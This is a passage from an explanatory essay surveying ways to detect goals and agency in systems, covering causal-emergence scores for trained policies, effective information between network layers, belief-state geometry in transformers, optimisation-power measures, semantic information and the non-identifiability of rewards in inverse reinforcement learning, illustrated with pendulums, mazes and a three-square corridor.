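2. They used the Gaussian formula to estimate how much information each unit carried about every other unit one step later.
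3. They split the units into two groups that shared as little of this information as possible, using an approximate method.
4. They averaged the activations within each group, which left two numbers per time step.
5. They decomposed the information that these two numbers carried about their next values, and added downward causation to causal decoupling.

Pigozzi and Levin call the result causal emergence, but unlike Hoel's measure, it involves no interventions and no search for a best scale. The Gaussian formula detects only linear relationships, so it gives 0 if one unit's activation is the square of a second unit's activation, and the second is equally often positive and negative. Averaging can also cancel out two units that always move in opposite directions.

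To compare the score with reward, they described the score's course by features such as slope, range and number of peaks, and compressed these into two numbers. They found which direction of change in these numbers went with higher reward, and compared it with the direction the numbers had moved. An alignment of 1 means the directions were the same, and −1 means they were opposite.

| Task | Long-run alignment | Average step-by-step alignment |
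|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker (two legs, in two dimensions) | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Walker2D (two legs, seven body parts) | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Crafter | −0.95 | 0.00 |

The long-run figures compare only the start and end of the course. The near-zero figures beside them mean that individual steps moved towards higher reward about as much as away from it. Pigozzi and Levin conclude that the score follows a slow reorganisation of the network. They suggest that Crafter's negative figure may reflect more time spent exploring early on. The long-run alignments were significantly greater than those from random projections, but not significantly different from those of standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation. A high alignment doesn't mean that causal emergence rose as the network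 improved, since a change in the number of peaks could produce the same alignment.

The score did better as a forecast. Using data from the first fifth of training, it predicted final reward better than the best single standard measure in all six tasks. It predicted less well than all the standard measures combined in four tasks, equally well in one and better in one. Adding it to the combination improved the forecast in three tasks and did not worsen it in the others. It could therefore help an engineer decide which training runs to stop early.

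### Whether the score indicates agency

Pigozzi and Levin describe causal emergence as a measure of "selfhood" or agent integration. Testing this would have required some systems that are not agents, but every system in their experiment was a policy in training. The input-ignoring counter shows why such controls matter. If it stores its states as 00, 01, 10, 11, the next value of the left-hand bit is the exclusive-or of both present bits, which is a full bit of synergy. If the order is 00, 01, 11, 10, each bit's next value can be predicted from a single present bit, and this synergy disappears. Φ, by contrast, was higher for the second circuit. Pigozzi and Levin's Gaussian formula would miss the exclusive-or, but only because it cannot detect that kind of relationship.

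An untrained network is an obvious control. *Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) compares trained and untrained agents using an adapted version of the same estimator. The simulated agent moved around a small grid and learned to predict its observations, without any reward. Its slow recurrent units scored 1.42 on average after training, but 2.98 in agents with random, untrained weights. Its feed-forward units scored only 0.011. Shuffling the time steps reduced the trained score to 0.009, so the score does depend on the order of events, but most of it seems to come from the recurrent wiring. Training did change the balance between causal decoupling, which rose from −0.51 to 0.12 (this version of the estimator allows negative values), and downward causation, which fell from 3.41 to 1.22. The agent and its task were different from Pigozzi and Levin's,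 so this does not refute their forecasts, but it does mean that a high score is not evidence of learning, let alone of a goal.

Training can also increase synergy. Language models contain attention heads, which bring in information from earlier parts of a text. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) measured synergy between pairs of heads and found that it was dominant in the middle layers of several models. This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced scores on mathematics problems more than adding noise to random heads. This is good evidence that those heads matter to the computation, but a model can need them to solve these problems whether or not it has goals of its own.

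In Pigozzi and Levin's feed-forward policies, the activations at each step depend only on the current observation, so information can pass from one step to the next only through the environment. The activations predict their successors because, for example, the pendulum's angle now largely determines its angle a moment later. If an experimenter recorded the observations from one episode and played them back to the same network with its motor disconnected, every hidden unit would go through the same values and the score would be identical, although the network would be controlling nothing. Playing back the observations in random order would eliminate most of the score without changing the network. The score therefore describes the loop of network and environment during an episode. The playback argument applies to the recurrent policies too, though they can also carry information forward themselves.

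### Effective information between layers

Intervening on a network is one way to separate it from its surroundings. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020) measured effective information one layer at a time by setting all the units in a layer to random values and calculating how much information the next layer then carried about those values.

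Effective information is sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the information each connection would transmit alone, and degeneracy is the amount lost because connections overlap. A stronger connection does not always transmit more. A single connection to a sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, transmits most at a weight of about 2.72. At much larger weights, the output is nearly always close to 0 or 1, whatever the exact input.

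Mattsson and colleagues trained small networks to identify species of iris from four measurements and to read handwritten digits from images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels. Effective information changed most when the networks' errors were falling fastest, and it was generally flat once performance on new data stopped improving. Unnecessary layers added to the digit network showed little change. The measure thus seems to detect where learning takes place. But these networks classify flowers and digits, so the changes cannot be a sign that a network has acquired goals in the sense relevant to agency.

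The values also depend on how finely the experimenter divides the activations. A perfect copy of a continuous number would carry unlimited information, so Mattsson and colleagues sorted activations into bins. They report that the number of bins changes the height of their curves but not the general shape, and they recommend keeping that number fixed. But the choice can reverse a comparison between layers. Suppose one layer copies a single unit exactly, while another has two units that each output one of two values, depending on whether their own input is above the halfway mark. The copying layer has 1 bit of effective information with two bins per unit and 3 bits with eight, while the other layer has 2 bits in both cases.

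Finer bins also require more data. Mattsson and colleagues needed about 10 million random settings for layers of up to six units with eight bins each. The 64 units in Pigozzi and Levin's networks would have 8⁶⁴ (about 6 × 10⁵⁷) joint states with eight bins per unit.

The analyst must also choose the intervention distribution. *On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) adapts the method to decide which units to remove from a network. It replaces the uniform distribution with a Gaussian one, on the grounds that this is closer to real data, and it randomises only the network's input instead of each layer. Randomising only the input makes sense for pruning, since randomising a hidden layer may produce combinations of activations that no input would. However, the resulting quantity is different from the original measure, even though it has the same name.

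### Belief states in networks that predict

The clearest success so far concerns causal states and comes from transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Transformers learn to predict the next symbol, or token, in a sequence.

Until the first 0 appears, an observer of the even process has only probabilities for its hidden state. State A starts with a probability of 2/3. Seeing a 1 lowers this to 1/2, a second 1 returns it to 2/3, and it keeps alternating with each further 1. Each set of probabilities over the hidden states is a belief state. Two pasts that lead to the same belief state also give the same predictions, so they belong to the same causal state.

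*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for these beliefs inside trained networks. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences from a process with three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle. The points that an ideal observer would visit form a fractal. The network's residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, had 64 entries. Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the combinations of these entries that best matched the ideal observer's beliefs, and these combinations reproduced the fractal.

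Three results suggest that the pattern was not an artefact of the regression. The pattern emerged gradually during training. It held up when the regression was fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest. It collapsed to a point when the beliefs were shuffled across sequences.

Another process repeatedly generates two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. The network still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore learned more about the future than its training directly rewarded.

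Later work extends the result in several directions:

- *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) attributes the geometry to the statistics of the training data, regardless of the details of the architecture.
- Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into one stream of tokens. Tracking their joint state would take 242 dimensions and tracking each separately takes 10. The network used about 10.
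- *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports similar geometry in an ordinary language model, Qwen3.5-9B, when its prompt consists of sequences from such a process.
- *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches another language model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing the beliefs in advance. Of 13 leading candidates, only one passed tests of both prediction and intervention.

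A network can have this geometry without having a goal. The first transformer predicted a random process that it could not influence, and if the geometry comes from the data, any good enough predictor of the same data should have it.

A policy might differ from a predictor in the information it leaves out. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) treats a recurrent policy's memory as the part of the belief that the best action depends on. This resembles Brodu's decisional states, which leave out the wind if only rain affects the payoffs. The information a system leaves out might therefore be evidence of its purpose. However, a researcher must already have a utility function to work out which information the best action depends on.

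Restricted experience can produce similar gaps. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one hidden bit and a noisy reading of it. One action resets the bit at random, and another holds it in place. An observer who may hold the bit indefinitely needs infinitely many belief states, because every reading adds evidence. If a controller never holds it more than twice in a row, a finite number is enough to predict what the controller and its environment will do together. A simple representation may therefore reflect the controller's habits rather than its goals.

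Using the same mathematics, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) proves that any two streams of events can be described as two agents responding to each other. "Agent" here means only a device with inputs, outputs and memory, so the temperature and pressure in a storm would qualify. Some ways of dividing a system into agents give more compact descriptions than others, and transformers found the compact ones in the paper's experiments. Editing a transformer's belief about one agent changed its predictions almost exactly as the theory required. But how compact a description is depends on what the observer records. In one system, an observer who saw both agents' actions needed 8 dimensions to track the agents, whereas one who saw only one agent's actions needed about 22.

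### Rewriting a network without changing its policy

Measures on units have another weakness, because many different networks compute the same function. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) uses this fact to enlarge a trained network without losing what it has learned. The method duplicates a hidden unit along with its incoming weights, then halves the outgoing weights of both copies. Suppose a network's output is 3h₁ + 4h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two hidden units. Duplicating the second unit makes the output 3h₁ + 2h₂ + 2h₃. The copy h₃ always equals h₂, so duplication doesn't change the output for any input.

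The policy has not changed, but the units are more redundant because h₃ provides everything that h₂ does. This redundancy can change the result of a test for emergence. One test that Riedl and Rosas describe measures how well some quantity for the whole system predicts its own next value, then subtracts what each unit alone predicts about that value. Suppose the network's output carries 1 bit about its own next value, h₁ carries 0.3 bits about that value and h₂ carries 0.4. The test gives 1 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.3, and a positive result indicates emergence. Duplicating h₂ subtracts another 0.4 and gives −0.1. Riedl and Rosas warn that redundancy can make this score negative even when synergy is present, so a negative result is inconclusive. An engineer could still turn a positive result into an inconclusive one without changing what the network does.

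Other rewrites affect other measures. Many networks use rectified units, which output 0 for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not change the policy. The table shows how four approaches respond to these changes, and to replacing the planner with the lookup table on a fixed maze.

| Measure | Duplicate a unit | Rescale a rectified unit | Replace planner with table |
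|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-transducer | Same | Same | Same |
| Pigozzi and Levin's score | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Effective information between layers | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Regression onto known beliefs | Same | Same | Can change |

Rescaling a unit does not change Pigozzi and Levin's score, because they standardise every unit, but duplicating a unit can change it by giving that unit extra weight in its group's average. Duplication can also change effective information, because the experimenter sets the two copies to different values, which never happens when the network runs. Regression works after either change because it can use any weighted combination of units, but only if the researcher specifies which beliefs to look for.

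Measures of behaviour give the same result after any rewrite that preserves a network's function, but they cannot detect its mechanism. Measures on units can, but their results depend on how the network happens to be laid out. Merging identical units before measuring would deal with exact copies, but merging near-copies would require a threshold for how similar two units must be. Chen and colleagues deliberately create near-copies by adding a little noise to copied units so that the two can learn different things.

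Better formulas cannot remove the dilemma entirely. On a fixed maze, replacing the planner with the table is a function-preserving rewrite, so a measure unchanged by all such rewrites must give the two systems the same score. Telling them apart requires a measure that stays the same when units are duplicated or rescaled but changes when a table replaces a search. It also requires deciding how to score intermediate cases, such as a program that looks up the answer on half the squares and searches from the rest.

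## Goals defined by a system's dynamics

The planner and the lookup table both bring a walker to the maze's exit from every square. Some researchers treat such convergence as evidence of a goal. They start a system in many states, disturb it and see where it ends up, so they don't need to know how it works inside.

### A small target and a wide basin

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting states (the basin of attraction) into a smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly improving a guess is an optimising system, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess halfway through. The definition excludes a set of rolling billiard balls, because moving one of them changes the arrangement in which they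 come to rest. It also excludes a capped bottle of water, because the water never moves into a smaller set of states than it started in, and a drop placed outside does not go back.

By this definition, the damped pendulum, the thermostat together with its room, and each maze-solver together with its maze are optimising systems. The counter is not, because it keeps cycling through all four of its states instead of settling into a smaller set.

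Flint applies the definition to whole systems and does not try to identify which part optimises. A person who works to make money needs a liver, but on this view, asking whether the liver is an optimiser makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. The definition therefore doesn't require separating an agent from its surroundings, though someone still has to say where the whole system ends.

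The word "smaller" also requires a way of counting states. When gas escapes from a bottle in a sealed room, it spreads out evenly. If we count patterns of density, an even spread is a tiny target, because only one of the many possible patterns is even, but if we count arrangements of molecules, the target is almost the whole space, because nearly all arrangements are spread out. Flint counts arrangements of particles and concludes that the universe, which is drifting towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimising system.

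Optimising systems also differ in degree. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley will stop at a barrier, but a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over, which makes the combined system more robust. The robot also makes the system "retargetable", because a tiny change to its code could send the ball to the top of a hill instead. Other tiny changes would break the robot, so in some ways the combined system is more fragile than the ball alone.

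Retargetability might separate the planner from the lookup table even on a fixed maze. Changing one entry on the planner's map would move the exit. Retargeting the table would require changing at least every entry on the shortest route between the old exit and the new one. But a system can be easy to redirect without having a goal. A small lever can send a train down a different track, and a device that stored a hundred lookup tables, one for each possible exit, could be retargeted by turning a dial.

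### Bits of optimisation power

An older proposal looks at how unlikely a result was. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a measure that gives each outcome a weight. The score is

optimisation power = log₂ (1 / share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

A system that reaches an outcome in the top 1 in 1,024 therefore exerts 10 bits of optimisation power. A walker that reaches the exit of a hundred-square maze exerts about 6.6 bits, if the exit ranks first and every square has the same weight.

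The score depends on how outcomes are ranked, and the ranking can be chosen after the fact. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses scores 30 bits if we decide afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that attributing a goal should shorten the overall description of what happens. An arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes about 30 bits to describe, and saying that somebody wanted it saves nothing. A goal doesn't shorten the description of a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" is just as short as "it wants to land heads". Yudkowsky expects attributing a goal to help when we can predict a system's final result but not the steps leading to it. Like Dennett's test of usefulness, this depends on what the observer knows.

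The weights must also be chosen. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes them from a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least as good had a one in four chance under that distribution.

The post also considers scores based on utilities, since a ranking does not show how much better one outcome is than another. One version measures each outcome's gain over the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected gain that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose three outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 3 are equally likely by default. The best outcome accounts for three-quarters of the expected gain, so reaching it scores −log₂(3/4), or 0.42 bits. If we add an outcome with a utility of −1,000 that can never happen,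 the score rises to 1.58 bits. The post rejects this version because it is too sensitive to the worst outcome.

One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as far more optimisation power. The commenter argues that a better measure would reflect how hard an outcome is to reach from where the agent is, and that working out the right default distribution is "the entire problem".

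### Two pendulums with the same motion

A motor at the pivot can bring a damped pendulum to rest pointing straight up instead of hanging down, much as in one of Pigozzi and Levin's tasks. The hanging and upright pendulums both have an attractor, and with the right motor they move identically relative to their resting points.

Let x be the angle from the resting position, v the angular velocity, g the strength of gravity, L the length of the rod and b the amount of friction. The angular acceleration of the hanging pendulum is

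−(g/L) sin x − bv

For the upright pendulum, x is the angle from the vertical position above the pivot. Gravity pulls the weight away from that position, so the first term becomes +(g/L) sin x. Suppose the motor always pushes back twice as hard as gravity pulls. The total is then

(g/L) sin x − 2(g/L) sin x − bv = −(g/L) sin x − bv

This is the same equation, so the two pendulums have equally small targets and equally wide basins, and they respond identically to every push. A test that uses only this motion must give the same result for both.

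Unplugging the motor distinguishes the two pendulums, because it shows what the upright one would do by default. But the hanging pendulum also depends on gravity, without which it would not settle at the bottom. Someone has to decide that gravity is part of the background and the motor is not. The table shows how this decision changes the optimisation power when we divide the circle into 360 equal sectors and rank each pendulum's resting place first.

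| Default | Hanging pendulum | Upright pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| No gravity or motor, random starting angle, no initial swing | 8.5 bits | 8.5 bits |
| Gravity but no motor | 0 bits | No upper limit |
| Everything as it is | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The upright pendulum's score has no upper limit in the second row because a pendulum without a motor has zero chance of settling upright. This row probably matches most people's judgement, and it is also more practical because engineers can remove a motor but not gravity. The choice of default is less clear for trained policies. A policy that keeps a wheeled robot parked exerts 0 bits if the default is to send no commands, but it may exert many if the default is to send random commands.

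### Optimisers and agents

Dovetail, a research group in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of agents), accepts the counterintuitive conclusion that every attractor is an optimiser. Its page *Defining optimization* describes agents as a more interesting class of optimiser. The group says that agents, unlike a ball rolling into a valley, are "trying" to bring about a change. This position is consistent, but it means that convergence is not a test of agency and that "trying" needs its own definition.

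A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggests that optimisation requires only that a system's state moves up a ranking, whereas an agent also needs a utility function to choose between gambles. Suppose the outcomes A to E run from worst to best. One action gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, while another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. The ranking alone doesn't determine which action is better. If the outcomes score 1 to 5, both actions have an expected score of 3.4. If E scores 6 instead, the second action is better, even though the ranking is unchanged.

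Neither pendulum makes choices like this, so neither would be an agent. But a lookup table of the best moves for a maze with slippery squares, where every move is a gamble, would choose as if it had a utility function. Another commenter points out that we could also assign numbers to the holes on a hillside by how often a ball gets stuck in each. The commenter concedes that it would be circular to derive a utility function from a system's typical behaviour and then use it to measure the system's success.

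### Survival as the goal

Some researchers avoid assigning a target by assuming that every system has the same basic one, to continue existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this idea to separate semantic, or meaningful, information from mere correlation. Information that a system has about its environment is semantic if the system needs it to continue existing.

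In the test, researchers intervene to scramble some of the correlation between system and environment, let both run for a set time, and compare the system's viability with what it would have been without the scrambling. They then look for the most scrambling that causes no loss of viability, and the information that remains after it is the semantic information.

A bird that has hidden food for the winter is likely to die if someone moves it to a random forest, where its memories of the hiding places are useless. Moving rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble within a year. A hurricane lasts about as long over any other warm stretch of ocean. The damped pendulum and the counter would also have no semantic information, so this test excludes two systems that other tests wrongly include.

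In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's worked example, food is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row. The agent starts in the middle and knows exactly where the food is, which is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits of information. It can eat food up to one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle places. These have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are meaningful.

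Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and dies when the fuel runs out. They added errors to its initial heading towards food and ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Small errors had little or no effect on its expected lifetime, but beyond a threshold its lifetime fell sharply. The forager can tolerate small errors because it only has to pass near the food. If it sees food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre of its path, it can be off by up to 5.7° and still eat. Under their formula, that corresponds to about 5 bits of information about direction, and more precision would not help it reach the food.

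Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures depend on three choices:

- The split between system and environment. If the hidden food counted as part of the bird, its memory of the hiding places would be information about itself.
- The starting distribution. If the food in the worked example were always in one of the three middle places, knowing which one would have no value.
- The time horizon. Scrambling the bird's memory makes little difference to its survival over an hour, but it might kill the bird over a winter.

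They suggest making these choices objectively, by looking for the combination that gives the most semantic information. Such a search might even find agents automatically. They leave open which of their several measures the search should maximise, so some discretion would remain.

The scientist also chooses how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, because there are far fewer ways to arrange atoms into a living bacterium than into a dead one, so a system whose state is very uncertain is unlikely to be alive. But low entropy does not guarantee survival, and it can conflict with success. Suppose each maze's exit is in one of 100 squares, chosen at random, and we describe the planner only by its position. A planner that always reaches the exit has a final entropy of 6.6 bits, because the exit varies between mazes. A planner with a flat battery never leaves the entrance,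 so its entropy is 0 and it counts as more viable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention an alternative measure, the probability that the system stays within a set of acceptable states, but someone has to specify that set.

### Separate thresholds for goals and agency

López-Díaz and Gershenson judge agency by whether a system makes and repairs its own "constraints", the parts that channel its processes, as a cell makes and repairs its membrane and enzymes. They reject stability as a test. Their theory, published in June 2026, sets out four conditions, each of which can fail in its own way.

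| Condition | What the system must do | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produce and maintain the constraints it needs to continue | Order that does not maintain its own constraints, as in a flame |
| Goal-directedness | Favour states that keep it viable | Settling into equilibrium, or pursuing a goal set from outside |
| Agency | Use an anticipatory structure of its own to change how it interacts with its surroundings | Fixed feedback on variables that someone else chose |
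| Open-endedness | Rebuild its own range of possibilities | Adjusting parameters within a fixed range |

The hanging pendulum fails the second condition because it merely settles. The upright pendulum and the thermostat fail it because engineers set their targets. These different reasons separate the two pendulums without a default, but the condition classifies neither as goal-directed. The planner looks ahead, but it would also fail because engineers supplied its search program and its goal.

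López-Díaz and Gershenson propose measurements for these conditions. One index estimates the share of structures linking a system's sensing to its actions that both work and are maintained by the system itself, with each structure weighted by its importance to the system's survival. A cell should score high and a thermostat should score 0. Their test for anticipation requires that knowing the system's internal variables improves predictions of its future viability, and that disrupting those variables impairs the actions that keep it viable. The second requirement guards against internal activity that predicts behaviour without causing it. They describe these measurements as preliminary and say that investigators still have to choose the observables, timescales, disturbances and boundaries. They want investigators to state these choices and check whether the result holds under reasonable changes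 to them.

### Policies that survive whatever they do

The file that stores a trained policy's weights stays the same whether or not the walker reaches the exit. If the system is that file and the time horizon is one run through the maze, scrambling everything the policy sees does not affect the file's survival, so its semantic information is 0. Like effective information, semantic information therefore cannot distinguish a policy that heads for exits from one that heads for the top right corner.

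A longer horizon can change the result. If a developer tests several policies for a month and deletes all but the best, a policy's survival does depend on what it can observe. But the same reasoning applies to songs on a streaming service, which stay available because they suit their listeners' tastes. If the songs were swapped between audiences, more of them would disappear. Kolchinsky and Wolpert could reply that a song acquires no information while it plays, since they distinguish information a system stores at the start from information it gathers later. However, the weights of most deployed policies do not change during use either.

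López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that a trained language model on its own is not autonomous, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, sensors or standards of success. They allow that a model could be part of a larger system that did maintain these things, but then the candidate for agency would be the whole system. This seems a reasonable account of how a language model differs from a cell. However, a model that depends on people for its energy can still reliably pursue a harmful outcome, so failing the test for autonomy is no evidence that a model is safe.

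Survival measures apply more naturally to simulated characters that can die, such as the player in the game Crafter. Researchers could scramble what the character sees and measure how much sooner it dies. The result would describe the character's survival under rules that the game's designers wrote, but the network controlling the character would still exist after the character died.

### Choosing variables until a goal appears

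*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that observers create goals by choosing what to leave out of their description of a system. Goal-directed behavior leads from many starting states to one end state, which lowers entropy. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the universe never loses information about where things started. A goal can therefore appear only in a description that leaves something out.

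Samengo's example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so all the gas ends up on the left. An observer who ignores the demon could describe the gas as having the goal of shrinking. But the demon has to record where each molecule came from, and if the observer includes the demon's memory in the system, the total entropy stays constant and the gas no longer appears to have a goal.

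A frictionless pendulum can seem to have a goal if an observer ignores part of its state. If we release it from rest at any small angle, it passes through the bottom after a quarter of its period. An observer who records only the angle, at the start and at that moment, sees many starting points lead to one result. The information about the starting angle is now in the pendulum's speed, which the observer didn't record. But the pendulum immediately swings past the bottom, and if someone pushes it on the way down, it will be somewhere else at the chosen moment. It therefore fails Flint's requirement that a system still reach its target after a disturbance.

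For some systems, no fixed choice of variable makes entropy fall. If the counter is equally likely to start at any of its four numbers, all four are still equally likely after every step, so any fixed variable that depends on the number, such as whether it is odd, has the same entropy at every step. An observer could make the entropy fall by changing the variable from one step to the next, but that is the kind of labelling that let a rock implement any automaton without inputs.

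Samengo also accepts that observers must check that the system reaches the same end from many starting points, and that they will predict badly if they see purpose everywhere. If the demon sometimes stops working, an observer who says the gas "wants to shrink" will be wrong whenever it does. The argument therefore shows that a goal needs an incomplete description, but not that observers can find any goal they like in any system. For example, the damped pendulum settles at the bottom for every observer who tracks its angle and speed and ignores the heat from friction.

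Observers can still describe the same convergence in several ways. If the exit is in the top right corner, a walker that always ends up there also ends up in the top row and in the right-hand column. The corner, the row and the column are all small targets with the same basin, and the walker's motion in that maze gives no reason to call one of them the goal rather than another.

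## Why behaviour does not fix a single goal

Moving the exit would show whether a walker heads for the exit or for the top right corner. But some rival goals fit a walker's behaviour in every maze an experimenter could build. Many of the proofs of this come from inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a system's reward function from its behaviour.

A corridor of three squares, numbered from left to right, is enough to illustrate the main results. At each step a walker moves left or right, staying where it is if it moves into the left-hand wall. The run ends when it reaches the exit at square 3. Only reaching the exit earns a reward, which is 1, and each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's. The example policy always moves right. It scores 1 from square 2 and 0.9 from square 1, and no other policy does as well from both.

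### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy scores 0, so every policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that the zero reward therefore fits anything a system does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) treats the large number of rewards that fit as a key problem for the field. Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This excludes the zero reward, but it also requires a cap on the size of rewards, since multiplying them all by 100 makes the margin 100 times larger.

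Many nonzero rewards also fit the behaviour. Going right would still be the best policy if entering the middle square scored anything from −0.9 to 0.21, so the walker might like that square a little or dislike it a lot.

Larger changes are possible if the reward can depend on both the square the walker leaves and the one it enters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes several, including potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced. Someone assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each square and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

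new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount, 0.9 in the corridor. Suppose the middle square has a potential of 10 and the others have 0.

| Move | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 into the wall | 0 | 0 |
| Square 1 to square 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Square 2 to square 1 | 0 | −10 |
| Square 2 to the exit | 1 | −9 |

Going right is still best under the new reward, even though that reward seems to favour the middle square and penalise the exit. From square 1, walking to the exit earns 9 and then 90% of −9, a total of 0.9. Going back and forth between squares 1 and 2 earns 9 and then 90% of −10, which cancel out, as they do on every later round trip. Whatever the walker gains by entering a square, it loses when it leaves. If it could stand still in the middle, it would lose 1 at every step, and these losses would eventually cancel the 9. In this maze and every other,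 the potential therefore changes a policy's total only by an amount that depends on the starting square, which the policy cannot affect.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also considers multiplying all rewards by a positive number and adding a constant to them. Multiplying never changes the best policy. Adding a constant is guaranteed not to change it only if the walker cannot end the run early. In the corridor, a bonus of 1 per step would make staying forever, for a total of 10, better than leaving, for a total of 2.8.

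The reward for an impossible move can take any value without affecting behaviour. If a walker cannot jump directly from square 1 to the exit, it might value that jump at 1,000 or −1,000, and an observer could not tell which until someone built a door that made the move possible.

### When the system may be irrational

All these results assume that the walker chooses the best policy for its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because people make systematic mistakes. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and bias. They also assume that the observer knows the person's complete policy and surroundings, so the observer would learn nothing new by watching for longer.

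Any reward function can go with any policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is short, since one can always choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. The following four pairs of planner and reward function all produce the corridor policy.

| Planner | Reward | Resulting description of the walker |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: seeks the highest total | 1 for the exit | Wants the exit and heads for it |
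| Anti-rational: seeks the lowest total | −1 for the exit | Hates the exit and always does what it hates most |
| Indifferent: goes right whatever the reward | 0 | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: seeks the highest immediate reward | 1 for every move to the right | Wants to move right |

Suppose there are only three possible rewards: for the exit, for square 1 and for nothing. The corridor has four policies that always make the same move from the same square. A planner assigns one of these policies to each reward, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 planners. For each reward, exactly 16 planners produce the observed policy. An observer who considers all 64 equally likely therefore learns nothing about the reward from the policy.

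Watching the walkers in more mazes will not distinguish a rational walker that wants to reach the exit from an anti-rational one that hates exits and always does the worst thing by its own standards. If someone moves the exit, both walkers will still head for it, because the anti-rational walker's reversed goal and reversed way of choosing cancel out in every maze.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't single out one goal, even though the anti-rational explanation seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. Any pair that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce the policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the policy's own. The indifferent and greedy pairs need little beyond the policy itself, so they are close to this minimum. Turning a rational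 pair into an anti-rational one adds only a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming a proof, that the account of a person that most of us would accept is longer than these, because it would have to specify every bias exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. If this is right, a preference for simplicity favours the silly accounts over the sensible one.

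Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of the behaviour is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that in any reasonable language it takes little code to reverse a sign or ignore an input. That seems fair, though which languages count as reasonable is a matter of judgement.

The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting an agent's behaviour, but it does matter for helping the agent. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, no evidence can change their relative probability, but either can be used to predict. An engineer who wants to know where the walker will go can use the rational or the anti-rational description, but someone who wants to help the walker has to choose between them. Suppose the helper can hold the exit open or lock it.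 If the helper doesn't know how the walker feels about the exit, either choice might be completely wrong, and tossing a coin only halves the worst expected loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, its loss under some reward is at least half the worst possible.

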